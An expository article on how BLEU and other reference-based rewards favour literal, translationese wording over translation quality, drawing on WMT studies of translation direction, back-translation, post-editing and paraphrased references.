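# When reward signals favour imitation of reference style over actual quality

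## What a reference-based reward is and what translationese is

A reference is a text treated as a model answer. Developers score a language system's outputs by comparing them with references, and they use the scores to decide which of their systems is better. They can also train on the scores. A reference-based reward is a training signal that rises as an output gets closer to a reference. An output can get closer by being a better answer or by using more of the reference's wording. Researchers in machine translation have studied the difference between these two most closely, because human translations have measurable habits of wording, which linguists call translationese.

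*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben" as a typical German reference for the newspaper headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The German keeps the English order, with the bells first and the churches after. Suppose one translation system produces the same sentence with *weil* in place of *da* (both mean "because"). Another produces "Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen" (roughly "The problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin"), which a linguist wrote as a paraphrase for the same study. Both are good translations, but a score that counts shared wording will be much higher for the *weil* sentence because only that one looks like the reference.

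A metric is a procedure for scoring an output, usually by comparing it with a reference. The score becomes a reward when a developer uses it to adjust a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being adjusted is called the policy. For any input, it assigns a probability to every possible output.

### How BLEU scores an output

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU, the best-known metric in translation, in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human evaluation, which could take months. They started from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation.

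BLEU measures closeness by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A count stops at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference. Without that limit, an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would get a perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/7. Precision alone would also favour very short outputs, since "of the" matches almost any English reference completely. A brevity penalty, BP, deals with those. With the usual maximum of four words, the formula is:

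BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. At equal lengths both lines give 1.

The table shows the formula's scores for four German outputs. The only reference is the sentence containing *da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben*, and case and punctuation do not count. Two of the outputs are the *weil* sentence and the paraphrase. Another is a fragment, "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen", which leaves out the churches. The last is a free but complete version: "Harlems Kirchen geht es schlecht, und in St. Martin läutet keine Glocke mehr" ("Harlem's churches are in a bad way, and at St. Martin no bell rings any more").

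| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU, unsmoothed | BLEU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (*weil*) | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 1 | 0.735 | 0.760 |
| Paraphrase | 9/12 | 5/11 | 4/10 | 3/9 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.511 |
| Fragment | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Free version | 4/13 | 1/12 | 0/11 | 0/10 | 1 | 0 | 0.138 |

The free version gets zero in the unsmoothed column because the formula multiplies the four precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where this almost never happens. It happens often on single sentences, which a reward has to score, so developers smooth the counts. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven smoothing methods. The table uses one of the simplest, which adds 1 to both the matches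 and the total for runs of two words or more. Another of the seven replaces the first zero count with 1/2 and the next with 1/4, and would give the free version 0.073. A sentence-level BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which smoothing method was used.

Under any of these choices the fragment beats the free version, although it has lost half the headline.

Papineni and colleagues knew that good translations would lose points over wording. Their example was a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such losses to cancel out, since all systems take the same test and the references come from several translators with different styles. They even thought one reference per sentence would be enough, as long as the references did not all come from the same translator. This argument is sound for habits that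 differ between translators, but not for habits they share, such as keeping close to the source text. Freitag and colleagues raise this objection to scoring with several references, arguing that adding more does not remove a bias they all share.

A literal system and a human translator who have never seen each other's work can produce the same four-word runs because they start from the same source sentence. If both follow its order and pick the nearest equivalent for each word, they will often agree. Free translations differ more from one another because there are many ways to depart from the English and few ways to stay close to it. With the paraphrase as the reference, the smoothed score of the literal output falls from 0.760 to 0.511, but the free version still gets only 0.161.

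### How reference texts enter training

In supervised fine-tuning, the reference is itself the target. The model receives the source sentence and the reference up to some point, and training raises the probability of the reference's next token (a word or piece of a word). Training minimises the loss −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where π is the model, x the source and y the reference. This loss uses no metric and gives no credit for other correct wordings. When training raises the probability of *da* after *verstummen*, some of that probability is taken from *weil*. The loss treats tokens that carry the meaning the same as tokens that reflect the translator's taste.

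In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) samples its own translation, a metric compares it with the reference, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model. The objective is then the expected reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the *weil* sentence and the paraphrase a probability of one half each. Its expected smoothed BLEU is 0.635. Putting all the probability on the *weil* sentence raises that to 0.760 but adds a penalty of 0.693β. A smaller shift adds a much smaller penalty, and the first small step adds almost none, because the penalty is flat at the starting point. Some shift towards the literal wording therefore raises the objective at any finite β. The penalty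 limits the size of the shift regardless of whether the higher score reflects a better translation.

Training on such a score predates today's language models. Chen and Cherry took the 100 best candidate translations of each sentence, weighted each one's BLEU score by its probability, and adjusted their system to raise the total. To restrain the system, they penalised large weights, where a developer today would use a KL penalty. Their choice of BLEU smoothing method made little difference to the resulting systems.

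Training on preference pairs replaces the score with a comparison. A pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To label pairs using references, a developer may treat the reference as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one, or may rank two attempts by their closeness to the reference. The developer then uses the pairs either to train a reward model, which learns to give chosen responses higher scores and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, or to train the policy directly. The label doesn't record why a response was chosen. If the Harlem reference is chosen and the paraphrase rejected, the pair teaches a preference between two correct translations that differ in little except how closely they follow the English.

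### Translationese

The usual citation for the term "translationese" is Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) repeat his classic example in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*. English often joins an adjective to a general noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can carry this over as *en fånig sak hände*, but Swedish prefers *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). The noun construction is more common in translated Swedish than in original Swedish.

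Interference occurs when the source language affects the translation's word order, sentence structure or choice of words. The translation scholar Gideon Toury made it one of two proposed "laws" of translation in a 1995 book. *Translation Universals*, a handbook chapter by Laviosa and Liu, describes his distinction between negative transfer, where the translation departs from normal usage in the target language, and positive transfer, where it uses normal forms more often than other writers would. Positive transfer is harder to score because an evaluator can check every sentence and find nothing to correct. Toury expected experienced translators to show less interference, and readers to tolerate more of it when the source language has high prestige.

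Other habits seem to come from the act of translating, whatever the source language. Under Toury's other law, growing standardisation, translators tend to replace unusual features of a text with stock options from the target language. In a 1993 paper, Mona Baker looked for features typical of translated text that do not result from interference, and proposed several candidates for what scholars came to call translation universals. The best known is simplification, where translators might use a narrower vocabulary or resolve an ambiguity in the original. Another candidate is explicitation, which means spelling out what the source text only implied.

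Toury's laws seem to conflict, because one predicts that translations resemble other translations and the other predicts that each translation resembles its own source. In *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, Pym suggests that standardising and staying close to the source are both ways for a translator to avoid risk. He expects both to be strong wherever translators get little reward for taking risks. If he is right, the style of the references depends partly on how clients reward translators.

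The best evidence that both kinds of effect exist comes from *Translationese and Its Dialects* (Koppel and Ordan, 2011). Koppel and Ordan split European Parliament speeches, some originally in English and some translated into English from five other languages, into chunks of about 2,000 words. Their classifier used only the frequencies of 300 function words ("the", "of", "therefore" and so on), so it could not rely on topic. It identified the source language of translated chunks with 92.7% accuracy, which would be impossible without interference. With all five source languages mixed together, it distinguished translated from original English with 96.7% accuracy.

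In a harder test, Koppel and Ordan trained the classifier on translations from one language and tried it on translations from another. Between French, Italian and Spanish, accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 91.5%. When Finnish was one of the two languages, it mostly fell to around 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Some features of translationese still seem to be general, because accuracy in the Finnish cases rose above 80% when Koppel and Ordan kept only the 20 function words that best separated translated from original English across all the source languages. One word that marks translations is "therefore", which was nearly twice as frequent in the translated speeches as in the original ones.

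Many scholars reject the word "universal" for these habits. Laviosa and Liu report Juliane House's objections that translation always involves a particular pair of languages and that the supposed universals change with genre and with the direction of translation. Viktor Becher studied business texts in English and German and concluded that ordinary grammatical and pragmatic factors could account for the explicitation he found. The findings on simplification are mixed. Several studies of written English and Chinese support it in vocabulary, a broader study of Chinese supports it only in part, and the results for simultaneous interpreting are uneven. Little of this dispute matters for a reward, because a habit can distort a score as long as the references in use share it. Interference is more clearly relevant here, because a literal system can reproduce it simply by following the source.

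Translationese is a style and need not be an error. Twitto, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *SMT with Prediction of Translationese*, call the differences between translated and original text a statistical phenomenon, not a sign of poor translation. When Tirkkonen-Condit, in *Translationese*, asked people to pick out the translations from a set of texts, they could not easily do it. They judged by how many words and constructions specific to the target language a text contained, which sometimes misled them. So a classifier that counts function words over long stretches of text can find a difference that readers largely miss. This should concern anyone who builds a reward, because training also adds up small differences over many texts.

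At its extreme, translationese can become an error. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 subtitle sentences, including "I had an old bone to pick with you", which an older translation system turned into Swedish about choosing a bone. More often, the translations in their collection shifted the meaning slightly or used an unnatural word. The smaller language models they tested often gave the literal Swedish phrasing a higher probability than an idiomatic alternative, and did so more often when they were also given the English sentence. GPT-5, a much larger model, produced fewer such problems when it translated the same sentences. If a starting model favours literal phrasing, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to that preference, and a literal reference strengthens it.

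*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) describes the long-standing practice of building test sets in which about half the reference sentences are original text and their source sentences are the translations. When the reference is the translation, a score based on it reflects both the quality of the output and its similarity to one way of writing. Training on that score rewards both, so it is unclear which of them a model learns.

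The difference between matching the reference and translating well hardly matters while a system is weak, because correcting a wrong word usually improves both. It matters much more once the translations are accurate and most of the remaining gains in score come from wording. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) tested systems this accurate in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*. The system they tuned to paraphrased references scored about five BLEU points lower on the ordinary references than the one they tuned in the usual way, but professional linguists rated it higher.

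## How to check the direction and style of reference translations

Before turning reference translations into a reward, a developer should find out which side of each pair came first. Usually one person wrote one side and another translated it, but not always in the direction the system will translate. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible pairs into four groups.

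| | Reference is original text | Reference is a translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Source is original text** | Ideal, but not available | Source-original |
| **Source is a translation** | Target-original | Both sides translated from a third language |

The ideal pair would match a sentence by an English journalist with what a German journalist would have written in its place. Nobody knows how to collect such pairs, because turning the English into German requires a translator.

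Most of the evidence on direction comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs a contest between systems. In its news test sets from 2014 to 2018, half the text was originally written in the source language and half in the target language. This saved money because the same pairs could test both English to German and German to English. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) reports that every document in these sets is labelled with its original language. Checking the direction of a WMT set therefore takes minutes. Most training corpora have no such label, so developers have to estimate the direction with a classifier.

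### The human-parity claim

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people do. They tested it on the 2,001 sentence pairs of the WMT 2017 test set. About half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations of English news, so on that half the system was translating text back into its original language.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that this had helped the machine. They randomly chose 49 documents containing 503 sentences and showed evaluators three English versions of each sentence: a human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's. The evaluators, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, went through the sentences in document order, with the neighbouring sentences in view, and ranked the versions of each. This produced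 6,675 pairwise judgements, which a rating method called TrueSkill turned into one score per translation.

On the documents first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On those first written in English, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant. Google's system came last on both sets.

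Only eight of the 49 documents were originally written in English, so the second comparison is weak evidence on its own. But Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Microsoft team's own ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human translation led by about 0.05 on Chinese-original sentences and had no lead on the rest. The system scored more than 0.06 higher on English-original sentences than on Chinese-original ones, while the human translation's score barely changed.

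Graham and colleagues agreed about translation direction but found faults in both evaluations. The Microsoft evaluators rated only 92 distinct sentences originally written in the source language, each many times. Toral and colleagues used a ranking method that WMT had dropped, and their evaluators often disagreed. Agreement between the two professionals was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was even lower among the researchers.

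Graham and colleagues therefore ran the comparison again on source-original data. They calculated that they would need about 385 distinct translations to detect a difference of the size seen in the Microsoft data, and collected ratings for roughly 900 per system. The human translation averaged 80.3 out of 100 and the best Microsoft system 76.5, a significant difference. When raters scored whole documents, the order was the same, but with only about 110 documents per system the difference was not significant, and a developer could easily have mistaken that result for parity.

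Machine translation systems have since outranked many human references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines WMT evaluations in which professional annotators marked errors in both the human references and the systems' outputs. For Chinese to English in 2023, the reference came 12th of 16. In 2024, no reference came first in any of the three language pairs, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19. The 2018 claim was still wrong for its system, and a mixed test set can still hide a real difference between two sets of translations.

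### How much direction changes scores and rankings

Zhang and Toral repeated the check on the WMT contests of 2016 to 2018, which covered 17 translation directions. They used direct assessments, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how well an output expresses the intended meaning. For each direction, they compared the best system's score on the whole test set with its score on each half.

Scores were almost always higher on translated sources, but the size of the difference varied widely. The best English–Turkish system of 2017 scored 53.4 overall, with about 40 on text originally written in English and about 65 on English that a translator had produced from Turkish. Russian to English in 2018 showed practically no difference. In the 2018 data, the gap was smaller for language pairs with a better top system, and it was not clearly related to how similar the two languages are. If that trend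 has continued, direction should matter less to human ratings of today's much stronger systems.

These ratings are harder to interpret because the raters compared outputs with the reference and did not see the source. The two halves therefore differed both in the text the system received and in the kind of text the raters compared its output with. A later comparison on English–German systems found a correlation of 0.90 between reference-based and source-based ratings, so rating against the reference probably did not produce the whole effect.

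The order of the systems changed less than their scores. Zhang and Toral measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For German–English in 2017, τ between the full ranking and the ranking on source-original data alone was only 0.345. It rose to 0.939 when they treated systems without a significant difference as tied, so most of the movement was among systems that the evaluation could not separate. One exception was a rule-based Russian–English system from the company PROMT, which rose from fifth place in 2016 to a shared first place on original Russian.

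Graham and colleagues compared human and BLEU scores on the source-original and target-original halves. Human scores were higher on target-original data for nearly every system, by an average of 1.7 points for Russian to English and 18 for English to Latvian. BLEU scores were not consistently higher on either half. Of the 63 English–German entries, 98% scored higher on source-original data, while all 50 German–English entries scored higher on target-original data.

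The half that English-speaking journalists wrote scores better in both results, so the two do not contradict each other. Something about those sentences and their German translations, perhaps the topics or the way the translators worked, makes word overlap easier in either direction. A difference in BLEU between the two halves therefore cannot isolate the effect of direction. It is safer to compare two systems within each half and see whether the difference between them changes from one half to the other.

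BLEU was much less stable than human judgement on that comparison. The lowest correlations between systems' scores on the two halves were 0.703 for human ratings and 0.106 for BLEU, both for Turkish to English in 2018. Only about half a dozen systems took part, so a few changes in rank were enough to lower the correlation that far. Graham and colleagues advised WMT and other evaluators to leave target-original data out of test sets.

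### Back-translation

In target-original data, the source is a translation and the reference is original text, the reverse of source-original data. Translated text tends to be simpler and so easier to translate, which raises scores in general. With an original reference, an output also gains less by following the source's wording, and this can change which system scores highest.

Whether to use back-translation is the clearest example of a decision that depends on this. A developer takes text written in the target language, machine-translates it into the source language and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. These pairs have machine-translated sources and original target text, and there are often far more of them than human-translated pairs.

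In their study of tuning with paraphrased references, Freitag and colleagues built an English–German system in stages and tested it after each one. They first trained it on the cleanest 70% of about 38 million sentence pairs, then added back-translations drawn from about 264 million sentences of German news. The official 2019 test set contained only English originals, so they added the German–English test set with its two sides swapped. The scores below are BLEU, from 0 to 100.

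| 2019 test data | Before back-translation | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-original (German written first) | 35.6 | 43.1 | +7.5 |
| Source-original (English written first) | 42.3 | 39.4 | −2.9 |
| Both together | 39.6 | 40.9 | +1.3 |

A developer would keep back-translation after testing on the mixed set but drop it after testing on the official set. Results on the 2018 test set were nearly the same, as back-translation raised the score by 5.9 on the target-original half and lowered it by 2.8 on the source-original half.

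The loss also depends on who translated the references. Freitag and colleagues had a second professional translation of the same English sentences, and against that one, back-translation lowered the score by only 0.6 points, from 34.2 to 33.6. Direction is worth checking first, but two sets of references translated in the same direction can still lead to different conclusions.

BLEU alone cannot show whether back-translation made the translations of English originals worse. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) had professional translators judge the output of systems trained with and without it. The test covered both directions between English and German and between English and Russian, using 500 sentences from each half of the test data. The translators saw the source and the output but no reference.

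Human evaluators preferred the back-translation system in all four directions and on both halves of the test data, although the other system had higher BLEU scores on source-original data in three of the four. Native speakers who saw only the outputs also rated the back-translation system as more fluent in all three directions tested.

The same disagreement had appeared in the 2018 English–German contest, where a Facebook system that relied heavily on back-translation came first in the human evaluation. In the scores Edunov and colleagues list, it ranked first of 16 by BLEU on the target-original half and tenth on the source-original half.

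### Separating the easier source from the literal reference

One explanation for the swing is that a back-translation system has an advantage when its input is a translation, since it has trained on many machine-translated inputs. To test this, Edunov and colleagues took English sentences with their German translations and had professionals translate the German back into English, which gave them an original and a translated version of each source sentence. The systems then translated both English versions, and the German reference stayed the same.

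The translated English was easier for both systems. BLEU rose from 33.7 to 39.7 without back-translation and from 32.3 to 39.2 with it. The two systems also made similar gains in the other three directions, so easier input does not explain why back-translation looks so much better on target-original data. The BLEU gains may be inflated, because the new English came directly from the German reference and probably shares its structure more closely than an ordinary source would, but human ratings, which did not involve the reference, also rose.

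They also did the reverse, keeping each system's outputs the same and changing only the reference. For target-original data, they had professionals translate the source sentences, so that each one had both an original reference and a translated one. The table gives the BLEU score of the system without back-translation, the score of the system with it, and the difference.

| Direction | Original text as reference | Translation as reference |
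|---|---|---|
| English–German | 31.3, 38.9 (+7.6) | 39.5, 41.8 (+2.3) |
| German–English | 43.0, 48.7 (+5.7) | 63.6, 61.2 (−2.4) |
| English–Russian | 40.5, 50.6 (+10.1) | 49.5, 50.4 (+0.9) |
| Russian–English | 31.8, 40.3 (+8.5) | 44.4, 38.7 (−5.7) |

The back-translation system's lead shrank in every direction, and in two the system fell behind. This is the best evidence that the kind of reference can determine which system scores higher, because the inputs and outputs stayed the same. A reward that used the translated references would have pushed a Russian–English policy away from the translations that professionals preferred.

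Riley and colleagues reached a similar result with one model that could write in two styles. They trained an English–French system on pairs tagged by whether a classifier labelled the French side as original text. At test time, the tag set the output style. The translated style scored higher on source-original data (40.0 BLEU against 37.7), and the natural style scored higher on target-original data (45.0 against 42.5).

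French speakers then judged outputs for the source-original half of the 2014 test set, where the translated style was ahead by three BLEU points. They found the natural style more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and the translated style more fluent in 24.2%. They also rated the natural style slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. The fluency raters agreed with one another only a little better than chance, so this is weak evidence that the natural style was better, but stronger evidence that the extra BLEU points did not come from better translations.

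### What current WMT sets leave unsolved

In 2019, WMT took the critics' advice and moved its news task to source-original test sets. This fixed the problem of easier inputs, but it also made every reference a translation, where previously half had been original text. The change clearly improved evaluation by human raters who look at the source. For a reference-based reward, however, it removed the half of the data on which literal output had no special advantage.

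References in newer test sets are still translations. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark on WMT24++, which expands the 2024 test set and has 961 source segments from news, social media, speech and literature. Its references are human post-edited translations, meaning that people revised an existing translation. Revision can correct errors but leave the sentence structure largely unchanged, so a developer cannot assume that careful editing has made the references natural.

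Some earlier research also recommended source-original data for training. Zhang and Toral describe studies from 2009 onwards in which older, statistical systems did better when they were trained on pairs translated in the same direction as the task. Edunov and colleagues object that those studies mostly measured success with BLEU, so part of the improvement may have come from a closer match to translated references. A developer choosing training data for a reward has the same problem if the test references were translated in the same direction as the training references.

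### Measuring how literal the references are

The direction of a reference shows that it is a translation but not how closely it follows the source. Several measures can help assess this closeness, each with a different weakness.

A classifier is the obvious choice when the direction is unknown. Riley and colleagues had few human translations of known origin, so they used machine translations to train their classifiers instead. One French classifier learned to distinguish original French news from English news machine-translated into French. Another learned to distinguish original French news from the same sentences machine-translated into English and back.

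They tested both classifiers on WMT sentences of known direction, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The classifier trained on translated English news scored 0.81 and the one trained on round trips scored 0.68. For German, the scores were 0.85 and 0.65. The first classifier may owe some of its advantage to topic, since American politics is more common in English news than in French. The round-trip classifier could not learn topic differences, because both of its classes had the same content.

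The two classifiers also gave different results on training data. On the same English–French corpus, one labelled 47% of the French text as original and the other 30%. When Riley and colleagues applied the classifiers to French news that was almost all original, they labelled 84% and 68% of it as original. A developer who uses such a classifier should first test it on text of known origin in the same subject area. Longer passages are also likely to help, since Koppel and Ordan's far more accurate classifier used about 2,000 words at a time.

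Simple counts need no training. Lexical variety is usually measured by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Toral and colleagues used it to check whether the Chinese sentences translated from English were simpler than those originally written in Chinese. The ratio was 13% higher for the original sentences (0.193) than for the translated ones (0.171).

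They had first cut the two samples to about 22,000 words each, which matters because the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer and words repeat. A later study of Chinese translations found ratios of around 0.74 in passages of about 85 tokens. Those passages were much shorter, not four times as rich in vocabulary. Type-token ratios are useful only for comparing samples of equal length, preferably on the same subject.

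Lexical density is the share of words that carry content (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and it tends to be lower in translations. Another measure, length variety, takes the difference in length between source and translation and divides it by the length of the source:

length variety = | |x| − |y| | / |x|

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the source and the translation. The idea is that a translator who keeps the structure of the source will also keep roughly its length. This can easily fail. In the Harlem headline, the English source, the literal German reference and the free paraphrase all have 12 words, so both translations get a length variety of zero. When Riley and colleagues switched their model to the natural style, lexical variety rose only from 0.255 to 0.260 and length variety moved in the wrong direction.

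Word alignment measures order more directly. An alignment program links each source word to the words that translate it, and the distances between linked positions are then averaged. A translation that keeps the order of the source has a low average. Linking the words of the Harlem headline by hand gives an average distance from the English of about half a place for the literal reference and about six places for the paraphrase that begins with the problems in Harlem's churches.

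In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag and colleagues applied this measure to four sets of German references for the 1,997 English sentences of the 2019 test set. The average distance was 5.17 for the standard WMT reference and 6.43 for its paraphrase. It was 5.27 for the second professional translation and 6.88 for its paraphrase. The linguists who wrote the paraphrases were asked to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

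The standard references score well above zero because German grammar moves words, especially verbs, and because links in long sentences can span many positions. The figures are therefore meaningful only for comparing references for the same source sentences. A higher figure also doesn't always mean a more natural reference. Nobody knows what the average would be if journalists had written the same content in German from scratch, and references written under instructions to change everything possible may exceed it.

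Word order is only part of a reference's style. The two standard references were almost equally close to the English order, yet the system without back-translation scored 42.3 against one and 34.2 against the other. Word choice must account for much of that difference, and an alignment program doesn't measure it.

### Listing the phrases that earn the score

For BLEU and similar scores, a developer can look directly at what the outputs have in common with the references. It is enough to count every four-word run that an output shares with its reference, add up the counts over the test set and sort them. Freitag and colleagues did this for Facebook's winning English–German system of 2019. (Their counts treat punctuation marks as words.)

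With the standard reference, the most frequent match was *, sagte er .* ("he said"), with 28 occurrences. The same phrase after a closing quotation mark matched 14 times, and *fügte hinzu, dass* ("added that") matched 8 times. With the paraphrased reference, no phrase matched more than three times, and the most frequent were "Wheeling, West Virginia", "von Christine Blasey Ford" and "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" (a magnitude 7.5 earthquake). A system has to get the facts right to match these, but it can match "he said" in almost any news story by keeping the order of the English sentence.

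Freitag and colleagues call the generic matches crucial for reaching scores above 40, but the counts alone do not prove that. The three phrases account for 50 matches, and a score that high on nearly 2,000 sentences requires thousands. German journalists also write *sagte er*, so a match on it is not necessarily translationese. The list is more useful for showing what kind of phrase repeats than for estimating how much such phrases add to the score.

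Comparing two systems gives a more informative list. In the tuning study, Freitag and colleagues looked for the runs of words that contributed most to the difference between a system tuned to standard references and one tuned to paraphrases. When the systems were scored against standard references, these were again reporting phrases, such as *Er sagte, dass* ("He said that") and *stellte fest, dass* ("noted that"). When they were scored against paraphrases, the runs were phrases with more content, such as *Menschen ums Leben kamen* ("people died"). A developer can compare a policy before and after training in the same way. If most of the new matches are reporting phrases and connectives, the reward has probably improved the policy's imitation of reference style more than the quality of its translations.

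### Graded measures

Most of these methods either sort text into translated and original or need a large sample. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue against yes-or-no classification because a translation can read naturally and original writing can be awkward. They propose scoring each translation by comparing it with other possible translations of the same source.

They began with English passages from novels, news, magazines, blogs and other web pages. A large language model translated each passage into Chinese twice, once with instructions to be literal and once with instructions to be idiomatic. They then fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, one on the literal translations and one on the idiomatic ones. For a translation y of a source x, the index is:

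T-index(y | x) = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x)

The index is higher when the copy trained on literal translations assigns y a higher probability than the other copy does. A rare name or an unusual topic lowers both probabilities by a similar amount, so the effect should largely cancel in the subtraction. This is an advantage over using a single language model, which might assign a low probability to a natural sentence because its topic is unusual.

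Liu and colleagues trained the index on passages from *Oliver Twist*. It separated literal from idiomatic translations with 95.8% accuracy on the same novel, and with 90% or more on other genres and on the output of a different translation model. Accuracy was 79% on German translations and 82% on French ones, though neither copy was fine-tuned on such translations. A conventional classifier trained on the same examples did nearly as well on *Oliver Twist* but fell to around 60% on the other languages. The index's accuracies are slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each test set.

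Those tests used deliberately extreme translations. On ordinary machine translations, the correlation between the index and expert ratings of translationese was 0.418, so the index accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings. That is too little to justify accepting or rejecting a single reference. The index should be more useful for comparing the average scores of two reference sets for the same source sentences, because much of the error cancels out. It also had a low correlation with BLEU and with COMET, a learned metric, so it provides information that those scores do not.

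Edunov and colleagues used language models differently, to find out what kind of text each system's output resembled. They trained one model on the German output of the system with back-translation and another on the German output of the system without it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower value means the text more closely resembles the model's training data.

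The two models had almost the same perplexity on human translations into German, 36.8 and 37.2, but on original German the model trained on back-translation output had a perplexity of 57.4 and the other 82.2. Both systems' outputs were therefore about equally close to the style of the standard references, but the back-translation output was closer to original German. That difference would hardly affect BLEU scores computed with translated references. Topic may explain some of the gap between translated and original German, since the outputs were translations of English news, but it cannot explain the difference between the two models, because both were trained on translations of the same articles.

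These measures don't show whether a reference is correct. A mistranslation can have varied vocabulary and a large alignment distance, and a reference for the wrong sentence would have both. Kim and colleagues found at least one annotated error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year. Some errors were stylistic, but others were additions, untranslated text or wrong names. Names were involved in 15% of the errors in the Hebrew–English references. Bilingual readers should therefore check a sample of the references against the source before anyone measures their style, since a reward based on a wrong reference penalises the correct translation.

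## Ways to make references less literal

Making a machine translation read more naturally can lower its BLEU score. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained an automatic post-editor, a model that rewrites a translation in the same language. They took 216.5 million sentences of German news, machine-translated each into English and back, and trained the model to recover the original from the round-trip version. The round trip introduces unnatural wording typical of translation systems, so the model learned to remove it.

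They then ran the post-editor on the output of an English–German system. Crowd-workers rated the fluency of each sentence out of 5 and marked whether it contradicted the source. The table gives the scores on the 2016 test set before and after post-editing.

| 2016 test data | BLEU | Fluency | Sentences without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original (English written first) | 38.2 → 32.2 | 4.49 → 4.59 | 94.4% → 95.0% |
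| Target-original (German written first) | 29.9 → 35.7 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 95.6% → 98.4% |

On the English originals, BLEU fell by six points, which would normally be enough for a developer to drop the post-editor. Yet the raters found the edited translations slightly more fluent and accurate. With a stronger system that had also trained on back-translations, post-editing lowered BLEU from 38.7 to 32.9 on the same originals but hardly changed the human scores (fluency went from 4.64 to 4.63 and accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2%).

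Freitag and colleagues suggested scoring each output against several references. They also suggested searching German and English news for sentences that happen to say the same thing, and having people remove the bad matches. The remaining matches would provide references that weren't translations, but close matches between independently written articles are probably rare. A year later, Freitag, Caswell and David Grangier tried a third approach, rewriting the references.

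### Paraphrasing by linguists

For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag and colleagues hired linguists to reword the German references of the 2019 test set. In a pilot with 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes and the scores barely moved. For the full set, the researchers therefore told them to paraphrase each sentence "as much as possible" without changing its meaning. The linguists had to read the sentence several times, note its key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, and then revise any phrases that were still too similar. Suggested techniques included starting the sentence at a different point, using synonyms and changing the structure.

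The test was whether BLEU would now rank the 22 systems in the 2019 English–German contest more as human raters had. Kendall's τ compares the two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

BLEU's τ was 0.72 with the standard reference and 0.79 with its paraphrase. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, of which BLEU put about 32 in the wrong order with the standard reference and about 24 with the paraphrase. Some of this improvement did not require paraphrasing, since a second professional translation, written from scratch by other linguists, reached 0.76. Paraphrasing that translation raised τ only to 0.77.

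The change was clearer among the best systems, which are the hardest to rank. Human raters put the Facebook system first among the top seven, but BLEU ranked it sixth with the standard reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked it first and put the other six in the same order as the raters did, apart from two ties.

Freitag and colleagues also compared three English–German systems chosen to differ in style. The plain system had trained only on human-translated pairs, the second added the post-editor, and the third added back-translations. The table gives their average human accuracy ratings, from 0 to 100, and their BLEU scores against different references.

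| | Plain | Post-edited | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of two standard references | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
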